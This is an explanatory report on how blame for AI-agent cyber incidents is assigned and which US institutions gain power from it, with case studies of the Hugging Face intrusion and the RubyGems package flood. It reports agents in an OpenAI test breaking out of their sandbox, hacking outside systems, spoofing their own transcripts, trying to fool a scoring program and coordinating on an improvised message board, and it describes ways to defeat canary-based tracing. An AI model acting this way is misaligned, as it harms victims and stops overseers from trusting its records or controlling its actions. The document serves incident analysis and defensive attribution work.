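# How blame for an AI incident decides which institution gains power

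## What attribution means and which institutions it can bring in

Attribution is a finding about who carried out an incident, or who is responsible for it, made with a stated or implied degree of confidence. In computer security the word usually refers to hacking, where investigators trace the damage to a machine, then to a person, then to whoever gave the orders. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to act over many steps with little human direction, add more possible culprits. The company that built the model may be to blame, and some people would say that the model itself can be. In the United States, the armed forces, intelligence agencies, police, regulators and courts each have powers suited to some culprits and not others. A finding of blame therefore helps decide who takes charge of an incident, and sometimes which institution gains power from it.

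### One intrusion, four culprits

Suppose a regional power company loses control of several substations, and 300,000 customers lose electricity for six hours. The logs show that an AI agent did nearly all the work. In under three hours, it scanned the company's network, found an old password, gave itself administrator rights and opened the breakers. The logs don't show who started the agent or what that person wanted.

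The case is invented but plausible. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a yearslong campaign whose targets included power companies and the Department of Energy. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, had responded to "numerous" intrusions in which attackers used AI agents, including intrusions at critical infrastructure organizations.

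If investigators conclude that a foreign army's cyber unit launched the agent, the case goes to the president's national security staff. They can consider sanctions, diplomatic measures, intelligence operations and action by US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, which has its own statutory authority. The president can also declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions. The justice system may still be involved, as it was in the China-backed campaign, whose details Jones drew from court records.

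If investigators blame an extortion gang for an incident, the case goes to the FBI and federal prosecutors. Since August 2026, the government can also bring in private contractors. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a program in which these contractors carry out surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign cybercrime organizations under federal direction. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must approve every operation in writing. The program covers criminal organizations abroad, so whether it applies depends largely on whether investigators call the intruders criminals or soldiers.

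The fault may lie with a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, for running a careless test or releasing an agent with weak limits. In that case, the natural venues are the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and the civil courts, where the power company can sue for its losses. Intelligence officials have also taken an interest in findings of developer fault. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force created in October 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes him on AI products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

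The last possibility is a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's limits. No US agency has an obvious claim to such a case. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm where no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Clayton rejects the idea that a system's autonomy absolves its maker. An official who agrees with him will hold the developer responsible for what the model did, but that doesn't settle who stops an agent that is still running.

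In real cases, more than one of the four findings can be true at once. For example, a gang can break into a power company with a model whose maker was careless. On November 13, 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that steers language models through the stages of an intrusion. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the bureau found a variety of malicious actors using it, with energy companies among the targets. Amazon linked the activity that its decoy sensors recorded to several separate groups with ties to China. The program's developer denied responsibility for crimes that others committed with it. Within weeks, there were several possible culprits for attacks involving the same tool.

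### Technical, legal and public attribution

People who argue about whether an attribution is "proven" often mean different things by "attribution". In 2019 the Dutch government drew a useful distinction between technical, legal and political attribution. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a survey of the law and of national positions by a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, reproduces it. Technical attribution is the factual inquiry into possible perpetrators, which in practice links an incident to particular machines, code, accounts or models. Legal attribution is a victim state's decision to hold another state responsible for breaking international law. Political attribution is a policy decision to assign an operation to some actor, openly or privately, without necessarily attaching legal consequences. It is called public attribution when a government or company openly names the responsible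 party.

*Whodunit in Cyberspace* (Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut, 2023) divides the technical work of attribution into three steps: identifying the machines, then the people at the keyboards, then the party ultimately responsible. It describes the last step as the hardest because that step depends on motive and on the operators' relationship with a government, and forensic data may reveal little about either.

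An AI agent mostly complicates the middle step. In the power company case, there may have been nobody at a keyboard when the breakers opened, only someone who had typed an instruction hours or days earlier. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, respond by asking separately which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. In their view, an answer to one question does not entail an answer to the next.

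The ARTEX alert shows why that independence matters. The program has no model of its own and relies on outside ones. The FBI found that attackers most often chose models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because they were capable, low-cost and lacked visible safeguards. An investigator who finds a DeepSeek model on an attacker's server therefore learns something about the attacker's budget, but very little about whether the Chinese government was involved.

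Governments often choose not to attribute an incident publicly. Kuehn and colleagues point out that a government may prefer to respond covertly, or may fear exposing its sources. According to the CCDCOE survey, France holds that naming a state is a discretionary, sovereign decision and that a government that stays silent keeps its right to respond. This makes it harder to trace power back to blame, since an unpublished finding can still move money and authority inside a government.

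US intelligence agencies grade their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low, based on the quality and corroboration of the sources. "Moderate confidence" does not mean a 50% chance that the judgment is right. Each grade applies to a specific claim. Amazon had moderate confidence that "China-nexus" groups were behind the ARTEX activity it saw, but that term does not go as far as blaming the Chinese state. An investigator could be nearly certain about the server, fairly sure about the operator and guessing about the sponsor, but headlines tend to merge the three claims.

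Institutions also differ in how much certainty they need. A prosecutor must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. A power company suing a developer usually only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. A president who wants to blame a foreign government in a speech faces no fixed threshold. The same evidence can be enough for a president to assign blame but too weak to win in court, which probably gives the executive branch an advantage when the evidence is only moderately strong.

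### When a state answers for an intrusion

Under a fairly settled rule of international law, the acts of state organs, such as an army or an intelligence service, count as the state's own, even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys its instructions. The acts of other people or groups count only under set conditions, chiefly when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later accepts the act as its own. The bar for control is high. In the Dutch government's view, paying a group is not enough. Malik and colleagues note that in the *Nicaragua* case the International Court of Justice found it was not enough even to finance, organize and equip a force, choose its targets and plan its operation.

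Malik and colleagues argue that writers on autonomous agents often apply the control test when they don't need it. If a military cyber command fields the agent, the conduct is that of a state organ, whatever executed the action. On their reasoning, if a foreign army's agent strayed from its assigned target into the power company's systems, the act would still be attributed to the state. If a gang that takes money from that army used the same agent, the act would not be attributed to the state unless investigators could show that the state gave instructions for that particular operation or controlled it. The link to the state is weaker still for a private company in the same country that only built the model.

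According to the CCDCOE survey, international law requires a state considering a response to act as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances. It does not require the state to publish its evidence. Estonia's government described the standard as "not absolute certainty but what is reasonable". However, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country itself commits a wrongful act, even if its mistake was reasonable. Germany adds that criminal courts and international law apply different criteria, so a US court's conviction of a foreign officer may support a claim against his government without settling it.

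### Who leads under the US response rules

The American rules for the first hours of a cyber incident depend little on who caused it. President Obama issued the main document, *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41), in July 2016. It defines a cyber incident by its effects, as an event on or through a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" systems or the information on them. An event caused by an AI agent acting on nobody's orders would therefore qualify, as would an attack by a foreign army.

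Federal agencies then work along parallel lines, each coordinated by a lead agency. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan turns the directive into a working framework. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, lists the current assignments.

| Line of effort | Lead | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, chiefly through the FBI | Investigate, gather evidence, provide attribution, find ways to disrupt the attacker |
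| Asset response | CISA | Help the victim protect its systems, warn others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Analyze threat trends, identify gaps in knowledge |
| Affected entity response | The victim | Keep operating, notify customers, manage legal risk |

A notice that Government Technology reprinted compares an incident to an arson, in which asset responders are the firefighters and threat responders look for the arsonist. The military's Cyber Command leads both kinds of response when an incident hits the Defense Department's own network, but it leads neither at a civilian power company.

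The FBI leads before anyone knows who did it because, according to the directive, significant incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". The later finding of who did it therefore does not determine which agency leads at first, but it affects whether the FBI keeps the case as a prosecution, passes its evidence to people planning sanctions or a military operation, or has a suspect it cannot arrest. The directive also makes "providing attribution" one of the FBI's tasks, which gives the bureau a large part in producing that finding.

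For a serious incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The draft plan rates incidents by severity, and those at Level 3 or above count as "significant" and may lead to such a group. The directive requires one when an incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the nation, again regardless of who caused it. Under the directive, the group is "not to alter agency authorities", so an agency can run part of a response for months without its legal powers changing.

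The arrangement is less solid than the table suggests. PPD-41 gave intelligence support to ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. Defense One (2025) reported that in August 2025 the then director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts of more than 40 percent to her office and a plan to move the center's core functions to another part of the office. The Cipher Brief noted that a congressionally mandated commission had valued the center's role in "rapid and accurate attribution" and had urged Congress to write the center into law. Congress funded the center but never passed the statute, which left lawmakers with fewer ways to contest the plan. PYMNTS later relayed a report that the White House intended to review PPD-41 itself.

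The institution formally in charge can also differ from the one that leads in practice. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy from the White House. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) recounts how the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly pushed the administration's response to AI hacking risks in spring 2026 because he thought the cyber director was moving too slowly.

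### How to recognize a gain in power

Empowerment here means a lasting gain in power, not just being busy during a crisis. There are five signs of it.

1. *Authority.* The institution may lawfully do something it could not do before, as when the August 2026 memorandum let Justice and Homeland Security officials approve contractors' operations against foreign cybercriminals.
2. *Budget and staff.* New duties without these may leave an office weaker. Frazier reports that the cyber director's office faced a growing workload while the president's budget held it at 85 employees and cut $3 million.
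3. *Lead role.* Others now have to coordinate through the institution.
4. *Access to information.* The institution can demand reports or records that it once had to request. Mandatory incident reporting by AI developers, which Clayton's task force is considering, would be a gain of this kind.
5. *Persistence.* The gain outlasts the incident, and preferably the officials who arranged it. A statute is good evidence; an announcement is weak evidence.

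These signs can conflict. ODNI faced deep cuts in 2025, but in October 2026 its director took charge of the Super Intelligence Force. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter gives the force 120 days to report and requires it to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". The director has a lead role, but so far no new legal authority and no assurance that the role will last.

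Causation is harder to establish. Agencies keep unused proposals, and a crisis is a good time to revive them. If an institution gains a power in September after a finding of blame in July, the finding may have caused the gain, or it may have given officials an opportunity to get a power they already wanted. The test is whether the proposal came before the finding.

The idea for the contractor program predates the AI incidents of summer 2026, so no finding about those incidents can have produced it. Trump signed the memorandum on August 12, 2026, but Mayer Brown traces it to an executive order of March 6 and to a national cyber strategy that had already promised to "unleash" the private sector.

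According to Frazier, by early June 2026 the White House had drafted an order on cyber resilience and on testing capable AI models before release, and the president had withdrawn it hours before the planned signing. If a similar order follows a later attribution, that finding might explain why the president signed this time, but not where the idea came from. The places to look for the finding's influence would be the objections that were dropped and any clauses that were not in the first draft.

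The timing fits better for the Super Intelligence Force. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Trump promised such a force in September, after the summer's incidents, although he had appointed an "AI czar" at the start of his term. The new step in October was giving the job to the head of national intelligence. These dates show only that attribution could have had an effect. The incidents may have alarmed the White House regardless of who was to blame. To conclude that attribution mattered, one would need some reason to think that Trump would have chosen a different official if the blame had fallen elsewhere.

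## Who holds the evidence about an AI incident

Assigning blame for an AI incident requires records, and no single party holds all of them. A victim's logs show what happened on its own machines. The company that hosts the model has the model's inputs and outputs, and whoever ran the agent has a record of the commands it carried out. The power company in the earlier example knew that an agent had opened its breakers but not who had started the agent. Most victims of an AI intrusion would probably begin in the same position.

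### The records and the legal routes to them

| Record | Who holds it | How an outsider in the US can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Server and application logs | The victim | The victim can hand them over; otherwise a subpoena or search warrant |
| Traffic and hosting records | Network and cloud companies | A subpoena for a customer's basic details, a court order for most other records, a warrant for contents |
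| Account data, such as names and payments | The company that sells access to the model | Usually a subpoena |
| Transcripts of prompts, reasoning and replies | The company that hosts the model | Generally a warrant for a customer's transcripts, a subpoena for the company's own |
| Tool-call logs | Whoever runs the agent | A subpoena or warrant, if investigators can find the operator |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer published them | A court order in principle; in practice, testing on the developer's terms |

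The main US statute on customer records is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires prosecutors to meet a higher legal standard to get more revealing material. Congress wrote it with email and remote storage in mind, and how it applies to exchanges between a customer's agent and a hosted model is less settled. Private victims have less power to obtain evidence than prosecutors. A company can sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena a provider for the account holder's identity, but it generally can't use a civil subpoena to get the contents of messages from the provider.

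When a developer itself runs the agent, there is no customer whose privacy the act protects, and the transcripts are the company's own business records. A grand jury can subpoena them, a regulator can demand them, and a plaintiff can seek them in discovery. These powers are much weaker abroad. A US prosecutor who wants logs from a model company in China will usually need the Chinese government's help.

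A log records what an agent did on one occasion. An investigator who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on the same task with different instructions and see whether the behavior comes back. Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so most companies would fight a demand for a copy.

Tool-call logs are easy to overlook. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company hosting a model sees only the calls to that model. The agent's tools and the program that runs them may be on a customer's computer, so a transcript can contain a request to run a command without proving that the command ran. Records also disappear unless somebody saves them. NIST, the NSA and CISA addressed this problem in practices they issued in October 2026.

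### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems, taken credentials and reached some internal datasets. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It didn't know which language model powered the system, or whether that was a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists.

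The route of the attack explains much of the uncertainty. The agents worked from an application they had taken over, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. To control the Hugging Face machines, they planted a script that checked a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site every five seconds for new commands. An investigator following the traffic would have arrived at the Modal customer's rented container and at Hugging Face itself.

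Hugging Face also had trouble reading its own evidence. It gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model with published weights. According to the company's later forensic account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), its staff had recovered some of the agents' logs from the container at Modal while fighting off the intrusion. Hugging Face matched these with its platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

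OpenAI held the other half of the evidence. It had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, only access to an internal server, Artifactory, from which they could fetch software packages. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents began exploiting a flaw in that server on July 8 to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

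OpenAI didn't recognize its own agents in the July 16 announcement. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. That activity wasn't part of the Hugging Face attack, but it led responders to an account on an outside storage service where the agents had staged their files.

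The link came on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the storage account and called the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to its own models.

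The victim had a hostname that pointed to OpenAI, but this was weak evidence because a criminal who had broken into OpenAI's server and attacked from there could have left the same trace. Only OpenAI could check whether its test had produced the commands, but it had seen nothing in the first alert that connected it to Hugging Face.

Responsibility was unusually easy to establish in this case. One company had built the model, hosted it and run the agents, so there was no separate operator to find, and both that company and the victim were willing to compare evidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked readers of Schneier on Security to imagine that the model had belonged to a Chinese company, and predicted an international crisis. The evidence would probably have been worse too. Without a developer willing to compare credentials, Hugging Face might have had thousands of logged actions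 without knowing who was responsible for them, while officials in Washington debated whether it was the Chinese government.

### What three inspectors could check

OpenAI then let outsiders examine some of its records. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on its premises between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the terms. OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's own investigation.

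The researchers worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had exchanged the messages and files on a message board they improvised from directory names on the Artifactory server. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. To check whether the transcripts were reasonably complete, the researchers picked 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

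The records are strong evidence about which models acted. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The original instructions limited agents to exploiting one specified flaw in a target program, which also supports the view that no person ordered an attack on Hugging Face. The records don't establish whether the model or its training was at fault. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from one another, but investigating that was outside the agreed questions.

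The transcripts also changed the accepted account of the motive. Hugging Face had inferred from the files involved that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement gave much the same explanation. METR found that many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed and had already worked out how to generate the correct answers. They wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they got those answers. In METR's view, they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A victim could hardly have discovered this from server logs. But the written reasoning is also text that the model produced, and it may not fully explain what caused the behavior.

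Some of the records were also unreliable. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" and came back immediately. METR found such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The copy of the message board may also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored the messages. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed them.

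The best check on this sort of tampering is a second record held by someone else. If a transcript shows a harmless command and Hugging Face's logs show an attack at the same moment, an investigator can see that something is wrong. That check is limited here because the agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines.

The inspectors could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI therefore controls the best evidence of how the model would behave under different instructions. The inspectors relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for their analysis because three people could not read so much material in six days. METR says it cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled it.

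OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits. METR stands by the findings, though it acknowledges that it was concerned about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

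### Tracing an agent to an account

Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their evidence by luck, and Chocron and colleagues want to make such connections routine. They use the Hugging Face case to illustrate how the victim can see the harmful actions and the company hosting the model can see which account made each call, but neither can link the actions to an account on its own. They propose planting a marker, called a canary, in material that the agent will read.

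Suppose an agent is running a phone scam. An authorized body, such as a police unit, takes the victim's side of the call and mentions an unusual reference code. The agent passes the code to its model in its next request. The police note the time and ask the model's host to search its logs for the code within a few minutes of that time. The host finds the session and the account behind it without having to show the police anyone else's conversations. It can then suspend the account or wait for a legal demand.

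In tests where the operator wasn't trying to hide, searching for exact codes recovered every code placed in a conversation and every code planted in a web server's response that reached the model. A cautious criminal can defeat the search by having another program reword everything before the model receives it.

For such cases the researchers use broader features, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page, which tend to survive rewording. A single feature is too common to identify anyone, so the method relies on combinations. The police might start with a list of *n* = 30 features, secretly choose *k* = 5 and plant them all. The host then reports any session that contains at least *m* = 3 of the five. To avoid being reported, the operator must remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 = 3 of the planted features without knowing which they are. To be certain of success, it would have to remove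 *n* − *m* + 1 = 28 of the 30, which would deprive the agent of much of the information it needs to do its job.

The researchers tested the method on web pages, simulated conversations and an agent that attempted fifteen hacking challenges. These results are for five planted features, with a threshold of three for the conversations and four for the web pages and the agent.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed features | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
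|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knows the list can hide most marked conversations at this setting. Planting nine features instead of five raised recovery under the same attack to 84.7%, and the rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. Even a low rate of mistaken matches is a problem for attribution. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search, a 1.5% error rate would flag about 150 innocent ones. An abuse team could use that list as leads, but it would be nowhere near proof for a jury. The estimate for hacking is rough because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

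The method fails if the attacker runs the model on its own hardware, because no outside host has logs to search. ARTEX users could do this with the DeepSeek models they favor, whose weights anyone can download. The method also fails if the agent never reads the planted material or if the host protects the customer. A match identifies only an account, and a spy agency can pay for one with a stolen card, so the search may lead to someone who knows nothing about the attack.

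A marker might have helped Hugging Face identify the source of the agents, and the company would not have needed to plant one. Any long, distinctive string that an agent reads can serve as a marker, and these agents had read Hugging Face's secret credentials. The company could have asked every major AI developer to search its logs for those credentials. But developers would have to agree to answer such requests, or Congress would have to require it, and the searches would have to cover logs of internal tests as well as those of paying customers.

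### Whether developers get to define the incident

A developer that holds most of the evidence can influence what people think happened, because it chooses when to speak, which period to examine and who gets to look. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that two days after OpenAI's first statement, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying the investigation was continuing. The full reports came out five weeks after that first statement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside researchers' report was 91.

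OpenAI's description of the main model changed during that time. On July 21, the company called it a "pre-release model", which suggests that it planned to release the model. A week later, it said the model was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. Both descriptions may be fair, but a regulator might respond to them differently. Outsiders had no way to check them, and METR's terms excluded the question of whether the model might have contributed indirectly to later products.

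Critics found the inspection too weak to correct this imbalance. In comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) posted to the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the agreed dates left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Another argued that nobody should call a report independent when its subject can redact it and decide whether to invite the researchers back. That reader wanted the law to require access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Greenblatt, one of the three inspectors, called the arrangement an excellent precedent, but said they had neither seen OpenAI's own report before publication nor confirmed its claims.

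Victims, outside researchers and intelligence agencies can limit a developer's control of the story. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role, and later published a detailed timeline from its own evidence. If OpenAI had played down the damage, it would have risked contradiction by Hugging Face. The outside researchers, despite their restrictions, reached a different conclusion about motive from the one OpenAI had first published. When the culprit is abroad, intelligence agencies may intercept messages between hackers and the officials who direct them, which no AI company's logs would contain.

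This reply is convincing about who carried out an attack and how, but much weaker about whether the developer was careless, because that depends on what its staff knew beforehand. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders learned that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the Artifactory server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5 the company found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. It took the server offline but resumed its hacking tests two days later. The public knows this because OpenAI disclosed it. Hugging Face's logs could not have revealed any of it, and US intelligence agencies face strict legal limits on spying on an American company.

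That was a damaging admission, and it is evidence that the company didn't hide everything it could. But another developer might not be so open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. A voluntary system would still depend on the developer's consent. The investigations by Senator Josh Hawley, the Federal Trade Commission and several states matter here mainly because investigators can use legal demands to get internal records that a company would rather keep private.

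Senator Chris Van Hollen has asked for federal cybersecurity agencies to get access to OpenAI's systems. So far, only outsiders invited by OpenAI have had that access, and the senator's request doesn't oblige the company to extend it. If Congress made access a legal right, the choice between CISA, the FBI and the NSA would matter a great deal, because each would search the same records for something different.

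## How long attribution takes and who acts first

Collecting and comparing these records takes time, and people have to make decisions before that work is finished. In six well-known cases, somebody named the culprit between three days and nearly eight months after the incident became public. Anyone who acts before then is acting on an early guess, and if the guess is wrong, powers granted because of it may remain in place after the mistake is discovered.

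### Six delays

Four of the cases predate AI agents. WannaCry was a ransomware worm, and NotPetya was destructive malware that spread worldwide from Ukraine. In the SolarWinds case, spies got into US agencies through a company's software updates. Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline after a ransomware attack. The table shows the number of days until the US government publicly blamed someone in these four cases, and until researchers or the developer did so in the two AI cases.

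| Incident | Became public | Culprit named | Days | Who made the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | December 18, 2017 | 220 | The White House, blaming North Korea |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | February 15, 2018 | 233 | The White House, blaming the Russian military |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | January 5, 2021 | 23 | Four US agencies, calling it "likely Russian in origin" |
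| SolarWinds, formal finding | December 13, 2020 | April 15, 2021 | 123 | The White House, naming Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| Colonial Pipeline | May 7, 2021 | May 10, 2021 | 3 | The FBI, naming the DarkSide ransomware group |
| RubyGems | May 12, 2026 | September 11, 2026 | 122 | Independent researchers, blaming OpenAI's agents; OpenAI then confirmed it |
| Hugging Face | July 16, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 5 | OpenAI, blaming its own agents |

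Investigators can have a good clue about who was responsible months before a government publicly blames anyone. WannaCry locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. Three days after it appeared, a Google researcher, Neel Mehta, pointed to code that an early version shared with tools used by Lazarus, a hacking group that security firms had tied to North Korea. By mid-June, the Washington Post had reported that the NSA had moderate confidence in a North Korean link. In October, a British minister blamed North Korea on the radio. The White House waited until December, 220 days after the attack began, when Thomas Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, made the accusation in a newspaper article.

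The count also depends on whose accusation is used. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya on July 1, 2017, four days after the attack. If the table used that statement, NotPetya would move from the slowest attribution to one of the fastest.

In the two shortest cases, the culprit largely identified itself. DarkSide ran an extortion business, so its victims had to know whom to pay. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials in its own agents' files. Neither finding required a government to expose a secret source. These six famous cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show whether attribution is getting faster. The two AI cases involved the same company, yet one took 24 times as long as the other.

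### The RubyGems flood

RubyGems is the public registry where Ruby programmers publish and download packages of code. On May 11, 2026, the security firm Mend.io noticed more than 120 suspicious new packages there. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and is on the registry's security team, removed them. He then found a flaw that let one party create accounts in bulk, but the flood began before his fix was ready. Mensfeld announced a "major malicious attack" on May 12, and the registry closed new sign-ups.

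Accounts of the attack's size differ. Mend.io's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* (2026), written while sign-ups were still closed, describes tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx counted just over 2,000 submissions on May 11 and 12. RubyGems reported removing more than 500 malicious packages. The count by Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx is probably more accurate than Mend.io's, since they had months to go through the packages.

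The purpose of the attack was unclear, because the information it collected was already public. Many packages contained scripts that copied meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils and published the copies on RubyGems as new packages. Edwards (2026), of the security firm Socket, named the campaign on May 13 in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*. Edwards said it might be spam, a test of the registry's defenses or an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage.

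But from the code, he leaned toward a skilled person. He took one choice of command as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", and thought three access keys were used as a precaution against losing any one of them. Mend.io wrote, "Someone planned this." SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* and a threat briefing from Tech Jack Solutions (2026) blamed "threat actors", the industry's usual term for hostile hackers. As late as July 7, Strobes' *MAL-2026-8174* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, listed the package "oaidx6135652" as ordinary malware, though the first three letters of its name turned out to be a clue.

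Several organizations acted on this reading. According to IsDown's *Temporarily disabling new user registrations* (2026), a copy of the registry's status notices, RubyGems blocked the accounts, arranged for a web firewall and tighter limits on new accounts, and reopened sign-ups on May 16. Most of this would have been sensible whoever was responsible. Some advice to other companies was less useful. Edwards told them to work out how the script had got onto their machines, but it could run without touching them. Adlam explains in *RubyGems May Attack* that the agents published a package and asked RubyDoc.info, a separate site, to build its documentation. The build ran the script on RubyDoc's servers, where it fetched the council pages and sent them back to RubyGems.

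None of this seems to have given a government agency any new power, but it could have. Edwards had suggested that the attacker might be showing off its ability to reach government infrastructure, and Mend.io had suggested that the flood might be reconnaissance. If a minister had repeated either idea in May, the flood might have become an argument for giving British intelligence more money.

### How researchers tied it to OpenAI

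The correction came on September 11 from outside government and the security industry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Von Arx runs the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit whose researchers worked on the report with others from the AI Futures Project. They used only the packages, which had been public, and conversations with the people who run RubyGems and RubyDoc.

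They had three main clues:

1. *AI authorship.* A program that detects AI-written text classified the sampled packages as entirely AI-generated. As Kitts and colleagues acknowledge, this pointed to AI agents but not to any particular company.
2. *Names.* Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning "openai". This is suggestive, but anyone can type those letters.
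3. *Behavior.* The packages resembled the work of agents that had taken over a little-used German wiki in May and turned it into a message board. The same researchers had exposed that episode a week earlier, and OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own.

The third clue was the strongest. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Agents that returned to RubyGems in June also sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The agents in the main flood in May sought different files of a similar kind, so the case for May was good but circumstantial until OpenAI commented.

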